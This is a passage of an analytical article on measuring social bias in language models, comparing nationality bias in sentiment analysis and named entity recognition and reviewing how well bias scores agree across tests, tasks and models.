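Splitting might have lowered the score of the group that contains the United States, but two-token names are not typical of rich countries in general. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, the 32 countries with two-token names had an average GDP of $871 billion, about twice the average for countries with one-token names. But the United States, with a GDP of about $21.4 trillion in 2019, accounts for most of the two-token total. The other 31 countries average only about $210 billion, less than half the one-token figure.

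A model may also know less about countries that its training data seldom mention. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, tried to predict the coordinates of 39,504 places from models' internal representations. Errors tended to be smaller for countries that the training data mentioned more often, but the correlation was mild. Larger models made smaller errors on every continent, but more unequal errors across countries. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, a relative measure that would rise if every country's error fell by the same amount, even though the gaps between countries would stay the same.

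### What happens when only the name changes

The best evidence that names themselves cause NER errors comes from *Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues, 2020), which replaced the people's names in the CoNLL-2003 test articles with names from the 15 most populous countries and left the rest of the text unchanged. BERT found 99.7% of common US names and 98.8% of Indian names, but only 85.8% of Indonesian and 84.2% of Vietnamese names. It found 88.5% of a set of "difficult" US names, which included Native American and African American names and names with other meanings, such as Madison and Brown.

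The sentences were identical except for the names, so the names must have caused the differences. The researchers suggest that the models had seen some names more often in training, but they didn't measure this. Ambiguous names may also be harder to recognize. For one older model, the hardest Vietnamese name was "My On", which consists of two English words and had an F1 of 0.379. There were only 20 names per country, so leaving out this one would raise the Vietnamese average from 0.842 to about 0.866.

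In the same experiment, BERT found about 90% of the Ethiopian and Nigerian names, while an older model that also used the individual letters of each word found 98.6% and 96.6%. BERT may have missed more names because it splits words into fragments, but the two models differ in other ways too.

Rarity and ambiguity don't affect every name in the same way. Pham and colleagues found that, among names that resemble organizations or bacteria, LLMs were generally better at recognising the more popular ones. For names that resemble minerals, recall rose slightly with popularity, then fell among the most popular names. Xiao and colleagues compared White, Black and Asian first names that have another meaning, such as Faith, Prince and Young. For every tool except one, the three groups ranked in roughly the same order as with ordinary names. Ambiguity therefore makes some names harder to recognise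 but doesn't explain why tools do worse on some racial groups.

Splitting names is also a problem outside NER. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined how the tokenizers of 12 LLMs split first names into tokens. Among 7,469 fairly common names, at least one tokenizer had a single token for 47.2% of the names typical of White people but for only 17.6% of those typical of Black people. They then compared 200 pairs of names matched on frequency, length and associated group, in which one name had a single token and the other had two or three. The models' internal probabilities for adjectives such as "excellent" and "worried" differed systematically between the two kinds of name.

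So splitting a name could affect judgements about the person as well as recognition of the name. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting is the cause, because they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in the training data. Their result still counts against the idea that sentiment errors come only from associations and NER errors only from difficult names.

### Tweets and newswire

The sentiment models learned from tweets, and the NER model from Reuters news stories of the 1990s. The BERT results above show how much the type of text can matter. Moving from news to Wikipedia lowered the F1 of the word-only version by 0.22 but left the context-only version almost unchanged, so it was mainly the knowledge of particular names that failed to transfer.

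Xiao and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they changed the training text but kept the models and the test the same. They fine-tuned spaCy and NeuroNER, a tool for medical records, on either clinical or general text, into which they inserted either a diverse set of names or only popular ones. The table gives the average difference between each group's recall and the overall recall, so lower is better.

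| Text | Names | spaCy, race | spaCy, popularity | NeuroNER, race | NeuroNER, popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| Clinical | Diverse | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Clinical | Popular | 0.094 | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.118 |
| General | Diverse | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| General | Popular | 0.059 | 0.326 | 0.062 | 0.324 |

Training on general text with only popular names made the popularity gap more than ten times as large in both tools. Training text can therefore create a large bias in NER, as it did in the simple sentiment classifier that Díaz and colleagues trained, where a small share of tweets caused most of the age bias.

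The difference between tweets and newswire didn't necessarily cause the nationality contrast. To find out, a researcher would need to train an NER model on tweets and a sentiment model on news, then repeat the nationality test on both.

### The same shift in easy and doubtful sentences

Two models can react equally strongly to a country's name and still get different bias scores. To see why, it helps to convert probabilities into log-odds:

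log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and higher probabilities have positive log-odds. Suppose changing the country lowers the log-odds of the correct label by 0.5 in both a clear sentence and an ambiguous one.

| | Clear sentence | Doubtful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Log-odds before | 2.94 | 0.49 |
| Log-odds after | 2.44 | −0.01 |
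| Probability after | 0.92 | 0.50 |

With two classes, a small drop in the score for the correct class leaves a clear sentence's label unchanged, but it can push a doubtful sentence just below 0.5 and change its label. If 5 of 100 sentences in a sentiment test are this doubtful, and 20 of 100 in an NER test, the same drop raises the false negative rate by 5 percentage points in the sentiment test and by 20 in the NER test.

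Probability-based metrics reduce the problem but don't remove it. The same 0.5 drop in log-odds lowers the probability by 0.03 in the clear sentence and by 0.12 in the doubtful one, so the measured difference is four times as large in the doubtful sentence. A metric based on log-odds would give the same value for both.

The arithmetic is certain, but it's unclear how much it contributed to the 2021 results, because the published figures don't show how close the test sentences were to changing label. The sentiment templates were deliberately simple, so many were probably clear cases. If the log-odds shift as much in sentiment analysis as in NER, the low bias score for nationality mostly reflects easy sentences, and harder ones might reveal more bias.

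### How comparable the two results are

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. Nationality was the "least affected" of seven attributes in sentiment analysis, but it was the only attribute tested in NER, so its NER gap can't be ranked against others. The sentiment result also comes from metrics that combine all six groups of countries, while the NER gap appears in the results for separate groups. The correctly averaged NER metrics were small too. Czarnowska and colleagues published separate sentiment results only for gender, so the sentiment average could hide a similar gap between groups of countries.

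The two tasks also used different models and templates. Some sentiment templates used adjectives, as in "Norwegian Music Awards were a disaster", while the NER templates used only country names. CoNLL-2003 labels words such as "German" as miscellaneous instead of as places, so adjectives would have tested a different class.

A fairer comparison would use the same sentences for both tasks. This would be easy, because every sentiment template that names a country already contains a location for an NER model to find. The tester could train several models for each task to check that the result doesn't depend on one training run. They could then report the shift in log-odds for each country.

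### The missing NER tests for age, disability and sexual orientation

Terms such as "elderly", "deaf" and "gay" are not names, so a test that asks whether an NER system finds them makes no sense.

A tester could ask instead whether the term affects the recognition of a name beside it. This matters for redaction, because medical records often mention a patient's age or disability close to the name. The test could work as follows:

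1. Write sentences with a name and a slot near it, such as "My ___ neighbour, Linh Tran, phoned this morning".
2. Fill the slot with terms for each group, including comparison groups such as "heterosexual", and with ordinary adjectives such as "tall". Keep one version with no adjective.
3. Use the same names in every version, and include some that the system often misses. If it finds a name almost every time, the added word has little chance to make a difference.
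4. Count how often adding the word makes the system lose a name that it found before, and how often the reverse happens.

Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 sentences with one name each, and adding "deaf" makes it miss 30 names it had found and find 10 it had missed. The miss rate rises by 2 percentage points. If the sentences are independent and losses and gains are equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven is about 0.002. If adding "tall" instead makes the system lose 12 names and gain 10, the effect of "deaf" does not come only from adding a word. The change in log-odds would also show whether other names came close to being lost.

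Some identity terms, such as "Young" and "Gay", are also surnames. Others, such as "Down syndrome" and "Tourette syndrome", contain a doctor's surname. A named entity recognition system might label such a word as a person, which is a false discovery and should be counted separately.

No published study appears to have run this test for age, disability or sexual orientation. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the test sentences that Mishra and colleagues built for NER, but those cover only gender, race and religion.

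The closest existing result concerns gender. Most of the tools that Xiao and colleagues tested did worse when a name's usual gender conflicted with nearby words such as "Mrs." or "son", although the estimates were imprecise. A word about identity can therefore affect whether a tool finds a nearby name, so similar effects for age or disability are plausible.

The same study provides indirect evidence on age because it compared names that were popular in the 1940s, 1970s and 2000s. The gaps between decades were at most 0.010, compared with up to 0.045 for race. But all of these were very common names typical of White people, so the result is weak evidence about older people with rarer names, and it doesn't show what happens when a text states someone's age.

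For sexual orientation, a tester could start from *WinoQueer* (2023), a set of 45,540 sentence pairs for measuring bias in language models. One sentence in each pair combines one of 60 common names or a pronoun with a term such as "bisexual" or "asexual", and the other uses a term for a non-LGBTQ+ identity. The tester could run an NER system on the pairs that contain names and check whether it finds the name in both sentences. Rarer names would make the test more sensitive.

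*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) describes a survey in which respondents said that NER could fail to recognise the chosen names of non-binary people, such as "A Boyd". These reports concern gender identity and the form of the name, so they don't show whether a word such as "gay" or "bisexual" makes an ordinary name harder to find.

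## How well bias scores agree across tasks

The nationality contrast comes from one NER model and two sentiment models. Other researchers have compared bias scores across many models, test sets and tasks. Their studies address three claims that are easy to confuse, because people describe all of them as bias "transferring":

- Bias inside a model predicts bias in a task.
- Bias in a model persists when a user prompts it to do a task.
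- Bias in one task predicts bias in another.

The studies also correlate different things. Some check whether two tests rank the same models as most biased, while others check whether one model has the same stereotypes under two conditions. A model can become much less biased overall while its stereotypes stay in the same order, so a high correlation between stereotypes doesn't mean two tests will rank models alike.

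### From internal bias to bias in a task

Most early evidence is against a link between a model's internal bias and its behaviour in a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation, but they studied an older type of word embedding, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 newer models, including BERT and GPT-2, which represent a word differently depending on the sentence around it.

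One study measured internal bias for gender, race and religion by how close the words for each group were to pleasant and unpleasant words, and by how much mentioning a group raised the probability of words such as "happy". It measured bias in tasks with two toxicity tests and with the toxicity and sentiment of text the models wrote. Every bias score was the variance between groups, so metrics that agree should have a positive correlation across models. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. For a separate set of metrics that measure stereotyping, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.10.

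These results are imprecise, especially for generated text. At most 12 of the models could generate the required text, and a correlation across 12 models has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant.

Part of the disagreement came from mismatched metrics, because the pleasant and unpleasant words relate more to sentiment than to toxicity. When Cao and colleagues replaced them with toxic and non-toxic words, all nine correlations with the toxicity metrics were positive, and one reached 0.91. Many were still not significant, but the change suggests that metrics agree better when they measure the same kind of bias.

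Task scores also depend on settings unrelated to the model's internal bias. Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, which controls how varied its text is, from 0.5 to 1.0. The share of its sentences that a classifier marked as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle et al., 2022) also found no significant correlation between internal and task bias. According to *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025), the 2022 paper attributed the conflicting results of earlier studies to incompatible metrics and suggested that templates and word lists also influence the outcome.

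### From plain text to a prompt

Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple avoided incompatible metrics by using the same sentences and metric throughout. The sentences came from WinoBias, and each mentions two occupations and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, the metric is the difference between how often the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. The researchers measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to continuations of plain text, and then with a multiple-choice prompt.

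The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in all four models tested. In Llama 3 8B, it stayed at 0.90 or above when the prompt included up to 100 worked examples, even if the examples contradicted the stereotypes.

The correlation can stay high even when the amount of bias changes. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a prompt, but the correlation was still 0.94 because the model mostly associated the same occupations with men as before. A prompt can also change which occupations a model associates with men. The researchers added a false statement that reversed the stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. With this statement, the correlation was −0.62 in Llama 3 8B but still 0.87 in Falcon 40B.

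For other attributes, the questions came from BBQ. With no examples in the prompt, the correlation in Llama 3 8B was 0.98 for age, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The age figure comes from only two groups, old and not old, with five runs each, so it mainly shows that the same group did worse both times. If the old group scored 0.55 and the other group 0.45 before prompting, and they scored 0.70 and 0.30 afterwards, the correlation would be 1 even though the gap had grown from 0.10 to 0.40.

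Sivakumar and colleagues also report results only for attributes that had significant correlations without debiasing, which excludes disability. The published figures may therefore overstate how well bias persists in general.

These results are consistent with bias failing to carry over between tasks. The gender experiment changed only the format and kept the same model, sentences and metric. Comparing sentiment analysis with NER changes the sentences, the correct answers and usually the metric. The correlation of 0.94 is also across occupations within a model, so it can't show whether the model most biased on one task is the most biased on another.

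### Ten instruments and ten models

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tested whether different instruments, each a set of test items with its metric, agree on which models are most biased. They ran ten instruments of 12 to 40 items each on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All the instruments measured gender bias related to occupations.

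Two well-known instruments, BBQ and BiasAsker, were of little use because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer such as "unknown". The table shows results for the other eight. A positive direction favours men or fits the stereotype, and a negative one favours women. The size is the average score, ignoring direction.

| Instrument | What the model does | Size | Direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
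| Marked Personas | Describes a person | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes a reference | 0.14 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
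| BOLD | Continues a text, which is scored for sentiment | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | 0.04 | 0.00 | −1.89 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that all eight instruments detected bias, because the 95% interval for the size of the bias excluded zero for each one. This test is too easy to pass, because random errors alone make any average that ignores direction positive. A consistent direction is stronger evidence. The direction was the same in at least 95% of resamples for the first five instruments in the table, but in only about half of resamples for Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval. The evidence of bias is therefore convincing for five instruments and weak for the other three.

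Reliability is how consistent an instrument's results would be on a fresh sample of items. To estimate it, the researchers split each instrument's items into two halves, scored every model on both halves and correlated the two sets of scores. Because half a test is less reliable than a whole one, they applied the Spearman-Brown correction, which turns a correlation of r between the halves into 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.40, for example, becomes 0.57. The correction is not meaningful for negative correlations. Discrim-Eval's two halves correlated negatively, so its impossible value of −1.89 means only that it had no measurable reliability.

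### How Kendall's W measures agreement

To compare the rankings, Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W, the measure of agreement behind the Friedman test in the sentiment results. Here, instruments rank models instead of templates ranking groups. The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of instruments and n is the number of models. To get S, add up each model's ranks across the instruments, take the difference between each total and the average total, and add up the squares of these differences.

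The ranking covered nine models because it left out Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to answer the hiring questions. If all eight instruments had agreed, the least biased model would have ranked 1 every time, for a total of 8, and the most biased 9 every time, for a total of 72. S would have been 3,840 and W 1. The totals from the published scores range only from 31 for GPT-5.2 to 47 for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 40. S is 270, so W is 270 / 3,840, or 0.07.

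With eight instruments, random rankings give an average W of 1/8 (0.125), so the observed agreement was slightly below the average expected by chance. The p-value was 0.83, meaning that 83% of random rankings agreed at least as well.

For example, Mistral Large was the most biased of the ten models on Marked Personas, BiasLab, Reference Letters and WinoBias, but it had the lowest score on the hiring test, 0.00.

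The test can't rule out weak agreement. The result would have been significant if W had exceeded 0.23, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.12 between two instruments' rankings. The test would miss a true average correlation of that size roughly half the time. The researchers also rebuilt all the instruments themselves instead of running the original software. BiasLab is their own instrument, and they designed the hiring test for this study. Leaving out BiasLab hardly changed the result (W = 0.08, p = 0.84).

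### Noise, or different kinds of bias

Instruments can disagree because they are too noisy to rank anything, or because they measure different things. Noise alone could explain much of the disagreement in this case. A standard formula gives the correlation to expect between two imperfect instruments:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Marked Personas has a reliability of 0.39 and BiasLab of 0.11. Even if they measured exactly the same thing, their results would correlate at only about 0.21.

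Guey and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by adding six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. If the ten newer models were too alike to rank, a wider range of models should make the instruments more reliable. Reliability did rise to some extent, from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA.

The six instruments that the researchers ran on all 16 models agreed no better when the comparison was limited to the six weaker models. W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the weaker six (p = 0.68), both below the average of 0.17 for random rankings by six instruments. The weaker models scored as more biased overall on only two of the six instruments. The researchers take this as evidence that the instruments measure different things.

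The experiment is less decisive than they suggest, because noise could still explain the result. Of these six instruments, only Marked Personas became reasonably reliable. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval still had no measurable reliability, and a reliability of 0.22 or 0.13 is too low to expect much agreement. The experiment also left out WinoBias and the hiring test, the two most reliable instruments on the original models.

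The direction of the bias is better evidence that the instruments measure different things. Models tended to follow male stereotypes when they described a person freely or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, but they tended to favour women when they had to choose between two candidates. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) also found a bias towards women in a more realistic hiring test, in which seven models decided whether to interview people based on their CVs. The significant effects that the models didn't mention in their reasoning favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Random measurement error wouldn't push nearly every model in the same direction.

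But two instruments with opposite average directions can still agree on how the models compare. Here are the scores of four models on the two most reliable instruments:

| Model | WinoBias | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.11 | −0.62 |

Ignoring direction, Mistral Large has the largest bias score of the four models on WinoBias and the smallest on the hiring test. But when the scores are ordered from favouring women to favouring men, it is at or near the end favouring men on both tests. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.6 for size alone and 0.5 when direction is included. Given the tests' reliabilities, the expected correlation is at most about 0.56, so 0.5 is close to the maximum.

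With nine models, either correlation could be due to chance. But the two instruments may largely agree on which models lean more towards men and differ mainly in where the neutral point lies. When Guey and colleagues ranked the models by signed scores on all eight instruments, W rose to 0.21, just short of significance (p = 0.09). They rightly argue that ranking models by signed score is different from ranking them by how biased they are. But their main result, that the rankings agree no better than chance, depends partly on their decision to ignore the direction of bias.

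Longer tests would help to settle the matter. To raise an instrument's reliability from r to a target r*, a tester needs to multiply the number of items by

k = r*(1 − r) / (r(1 − r*))

To reach a reliability of 0.8, Marked Personas would need about 248 items instead of 40, BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32, and the hiring test 38 instead of 12. These estimates are rough because the reliabilities used to calculate them have very wide intervals.

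### Age and socioeconomic status

Guey and colleagues repeated the study for age bias (younger versus older people) and class bias (elite versus working-class backgrounds). They were able to adapt eight of the ten instruments, which together had 124 items for each attribute.

For socioeconomic status, two of the eight gave only neutral answers. The other six again disagreed about the ranking (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). The preference for the less advantaged candidate was even stronger than for gender, with the models choosing the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. Their free descriptions of people still leaned slightly towards the usual stereotypes.

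For age, by contrast, the instruments agreed better than chance (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but Guey and colleagues discount this result. It covers only seven models, since two refused the hiring questions and a third gave no usable answers to the survey. The two instruments with forced answers also gave results in opposite directions. Leaving out BBQ and BiasAsker, as in the gender ranking, raised the p-value to 0.054, and leaving out the two instruments that varied least on age instead raised it to 0.14.

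The researchers may be too dismissive of the age result. A p-value of 0.054 is hardly weaker evidence than one just below 0.05, and removing instruments makes real agreement harder to detect. The original p-value would also remain significant after correcting for testing three attributes. The age result is uncertain, but the researchers' checks don't refute it, so agreement between instruments could depend on the attribute.

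### Question answering, sentiment and inference

The hiring test and Marked Personas differ in their items as well as their tasks. *CALM* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) keeps the design more similar across tasks. It inserts the same names, 50 for each of three gender groups and four racial groups, into 224 templates taken from existing datasets for question answering, sentiment analysis and inference. The bias score for each template is the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy, as a percentage of the model's average accuracy. The score for a task is the average over its templates.

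The 20 models' bias scores differed greatly between tasks. OPT-1.3B scored 37.8 for gender bias in question answering but 5.0 in sentiment analysis. Llama-2-7B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 13.3 in question answering and 39.5 in sentiment analysis. A company that chose between them by their question answering scores would pick Llama-2-7B, which had nearly eight times as much measured bias as OPT-1.3B in sentiment analysis.

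Gupta and colleagues don't calculate how well the tasks agree, but they published scores for both of these tasks for 16 models. These give the following rank correlations:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Question answering and sentiment analysis, gender | 0.26 |
| Question answering and sentiment analysis, race | 0.09 |
| Gender and race, question answering | 0.96 |
| Gender and race, sentiment analysis | 0.74 |

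A model with high gender bias in one task nearly always had high racial bias in the same task, but its bias scores in one task only weakly predicted its scores in the other. With only 16 models, the correlations between tasks are uncertain. A correlation of 0.26, for example, is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.7.

Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the same pattern in 20 models that process both images and text. They attached a photo of a supposed user to requests unrelated to the user's appearance: writing a story about an imaginary person, explaining a technical term or answering exam questions. They then compared the characters' jobs, the difficulty of the explanations and the accuracy of the exam answers between groups of users.

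The correlation between gender and racial bias was 0.49 for stories, 0.60 for explanations and 0.93 for exam questions. Between tasks, the correlations ranged from only −0.11 to 0.21. Hirota and colleagues conclude that a model's bias in one task doesn't generalise to others.

The gender and race scores may correlate highly within tasks because both reflect how easily a model's answers change for any reason, and not because sexism and racism go together in these models. In the exam task, better models had much lower scores for both gender and race (correlations of −0.81 and −0.84 with general ability), so ability could explain why the two scores rise and fall together.

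Something similar may have happened in CALM. Overall, Llama-2-13B answered 83.9% of the questions correctly with male names, 84.8% with female names and 83.1% with gender-neutral names. Its bias score was still 7.8, because the gaps on individual templates were larger and went in different directions. If every template had an accuracy of 84%, random variation alone would produce a score of about 10 with 50 names per group. The score may therefore measure sensitivity to names in general as much as bias for or against a group.

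Akyürek, Paik and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning*, tested the language model T0 on the same content in two tasks. They wrote statements about 16 stereotypes and presented each statement both as a question and as an inference problem. In the inference version, the correct answer was always that the given text neither supported nor contradicted the statement.

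On a scale from −100 to 100, T0's average bias was 19.4 for questions and 6.8 for inference. T0 was about equally accurate on control items in both formats, so random guessing does not explain the lower score for inference. The researchers suggest that T0 may have learned biased associations from the many question-answering datasets in its training data, which included no inference datasets.

The effect of the task depended on the kind of bias. On ambiguous items adapted from BBQ, gender bias was 43.6 for questions and 4.5 for inference, but racial bias was nearly the same for both (12.6 and 12.8). When the text made the answer clear, gender bias was instead lower for questions (5.1) than for inference (10.3).

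The stereotypes were fairly similar in the two formats. The published scores for the 16 stereotypes have a rank correlation of about 0.55. The link between Black people and poverty, for example, was the strongest for questions and the second strongest for inference. This fits the results of Sivakumar and colleagues. A model can have similar stereotypes in two tasks even though the amount of bias differs by a factor of three. Akyürek and colleagues tested only T0, so we can't tell from their study whether the two tasks would rank different models the same way.

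### How refusals change the score

When a model refuses to answer, there is no score to compare. Refusals are now common on tests with direct questions about people's identities. On four earlier tests for vision-language models, Hirota and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 81% and 100%. Their own test had no refusals because its requests weren't about the person in the photo.

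Leaving out refusals can change a study's conclusion. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, tested seven models on seven tasks. They conclude that models resist stereotypes when a task is obviously a bias test, such as deciding which of two people should get a role, but reproduce them when the test is less obvious, such as completing a sentence or filling in a blank.

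Their main metric is the number of stereotypical choices divided by the number of answered prompts, so it excludes refusals. By this metric, the results don't support the conclusion. In the decision task, between 91% and 100% of each model's answers were stereotypical. Four of the seven models scored higher on average on the obvious tasks than on the less obvious ones.

Kumar and colleagues explain that the resistance takes the form of refusals. But the models refused only 16.1% of the decision prompts on average, compared with 9.7% of the sentence completion prompts. Their main example is GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how this model's scores depend on how missing answers are treated. This is based on the assumption that the researchers ran every prompt they list for each task on the model.

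| Treatment of missing answers | Decision task | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the researchers do | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Count refusals as not stereotypical | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Count every prompt without a scored answer as not stereotypical | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The decision task has the higher score in the first two rows and the lower in the third. Refusals alone are not enough to reverse the order. The model refused 22.9% of the 2,478 decision prompts (about 570), but the published score covers only 1,227 answers. The responses to the remaining prompts, almost 700, were neither refusals nor scored answers, and may include off-topic replies and repetitions of the prompt. A perfect score of 1.00 is also surprising for so many answers. Other researchers should check whether the software that extracted the model's choices missed some non-stereotypical ones.

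The study still provides good evidence that bias scores depend on the task. On the obvious tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.91 on the decision task but 0.16 when it had to say which of two sentences was more plausible. On the less obvious tests, its scores ranged from 0.15 for continuing a story to 0.99 for filling in a blank. So how obvious a test is can't explain most of the variation. Part of the variation comes from the answer options. The story task offers a stereotypical, a neutral and an irrelevant continuation, while the decision task asks for one of two people and has no neutral option.

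The decision task also complicates Guey and colleagues' explanation of their results. They found that models favoured women and working-class people when forced to choose. Kumar and colleagues also forced a choice between two people, across gender, socioeconomic status and seven other attributes, and found that nearly all the answers favoured the more privileged group. The two studies used different models and questions, but the forced-choice format alone clearly doesn't determine which group models favour.

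Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, alongside the bias score. Counting a refusal as unbiased rewards a model for not answering, and leaving it out can remove the model from the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped out of their gender ranking because of its refusals on a single instrument, even though refusing to choose an employee by name is arguably the right response.

In sentiment analysis and NER, a refusal is rarely the right response. If a model refuses to classify a hotel guest's complaint because it mentions a disability, the hotel may never reply. If a model refuses to process a medical record, the names in the record remain unmasked. Testers should therefore count refusals as errors in these tasks and compare refusal rates between groups.

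### Comparing sentiment analysis with NER

None of these studies includes NER, and only CALM includes sentiment analysis as a task. The evidence that a bias score from sentiment analysis would poorly predict bias in NER is therefore indirect. It comes from other pairs of tasks, mostly for gender and race, and noise in the tests could also explain much of it.

LLMs make it easier to use the same sentences for both tasks, because one model can label a review's sentiment and list the names in it. The tester should first split the reviews in half to check how reliable the gap between groups is in each task, and should keep the direction of the gaps when ranking the models.

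The comparison would need more models than most of these studies used. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8 and the true correlation between the two kinds of bias is 0.5, the expected correlation between the measured scores is 0.4. A study would then need about 25 models to have a 50% chance of a statistically significant result.
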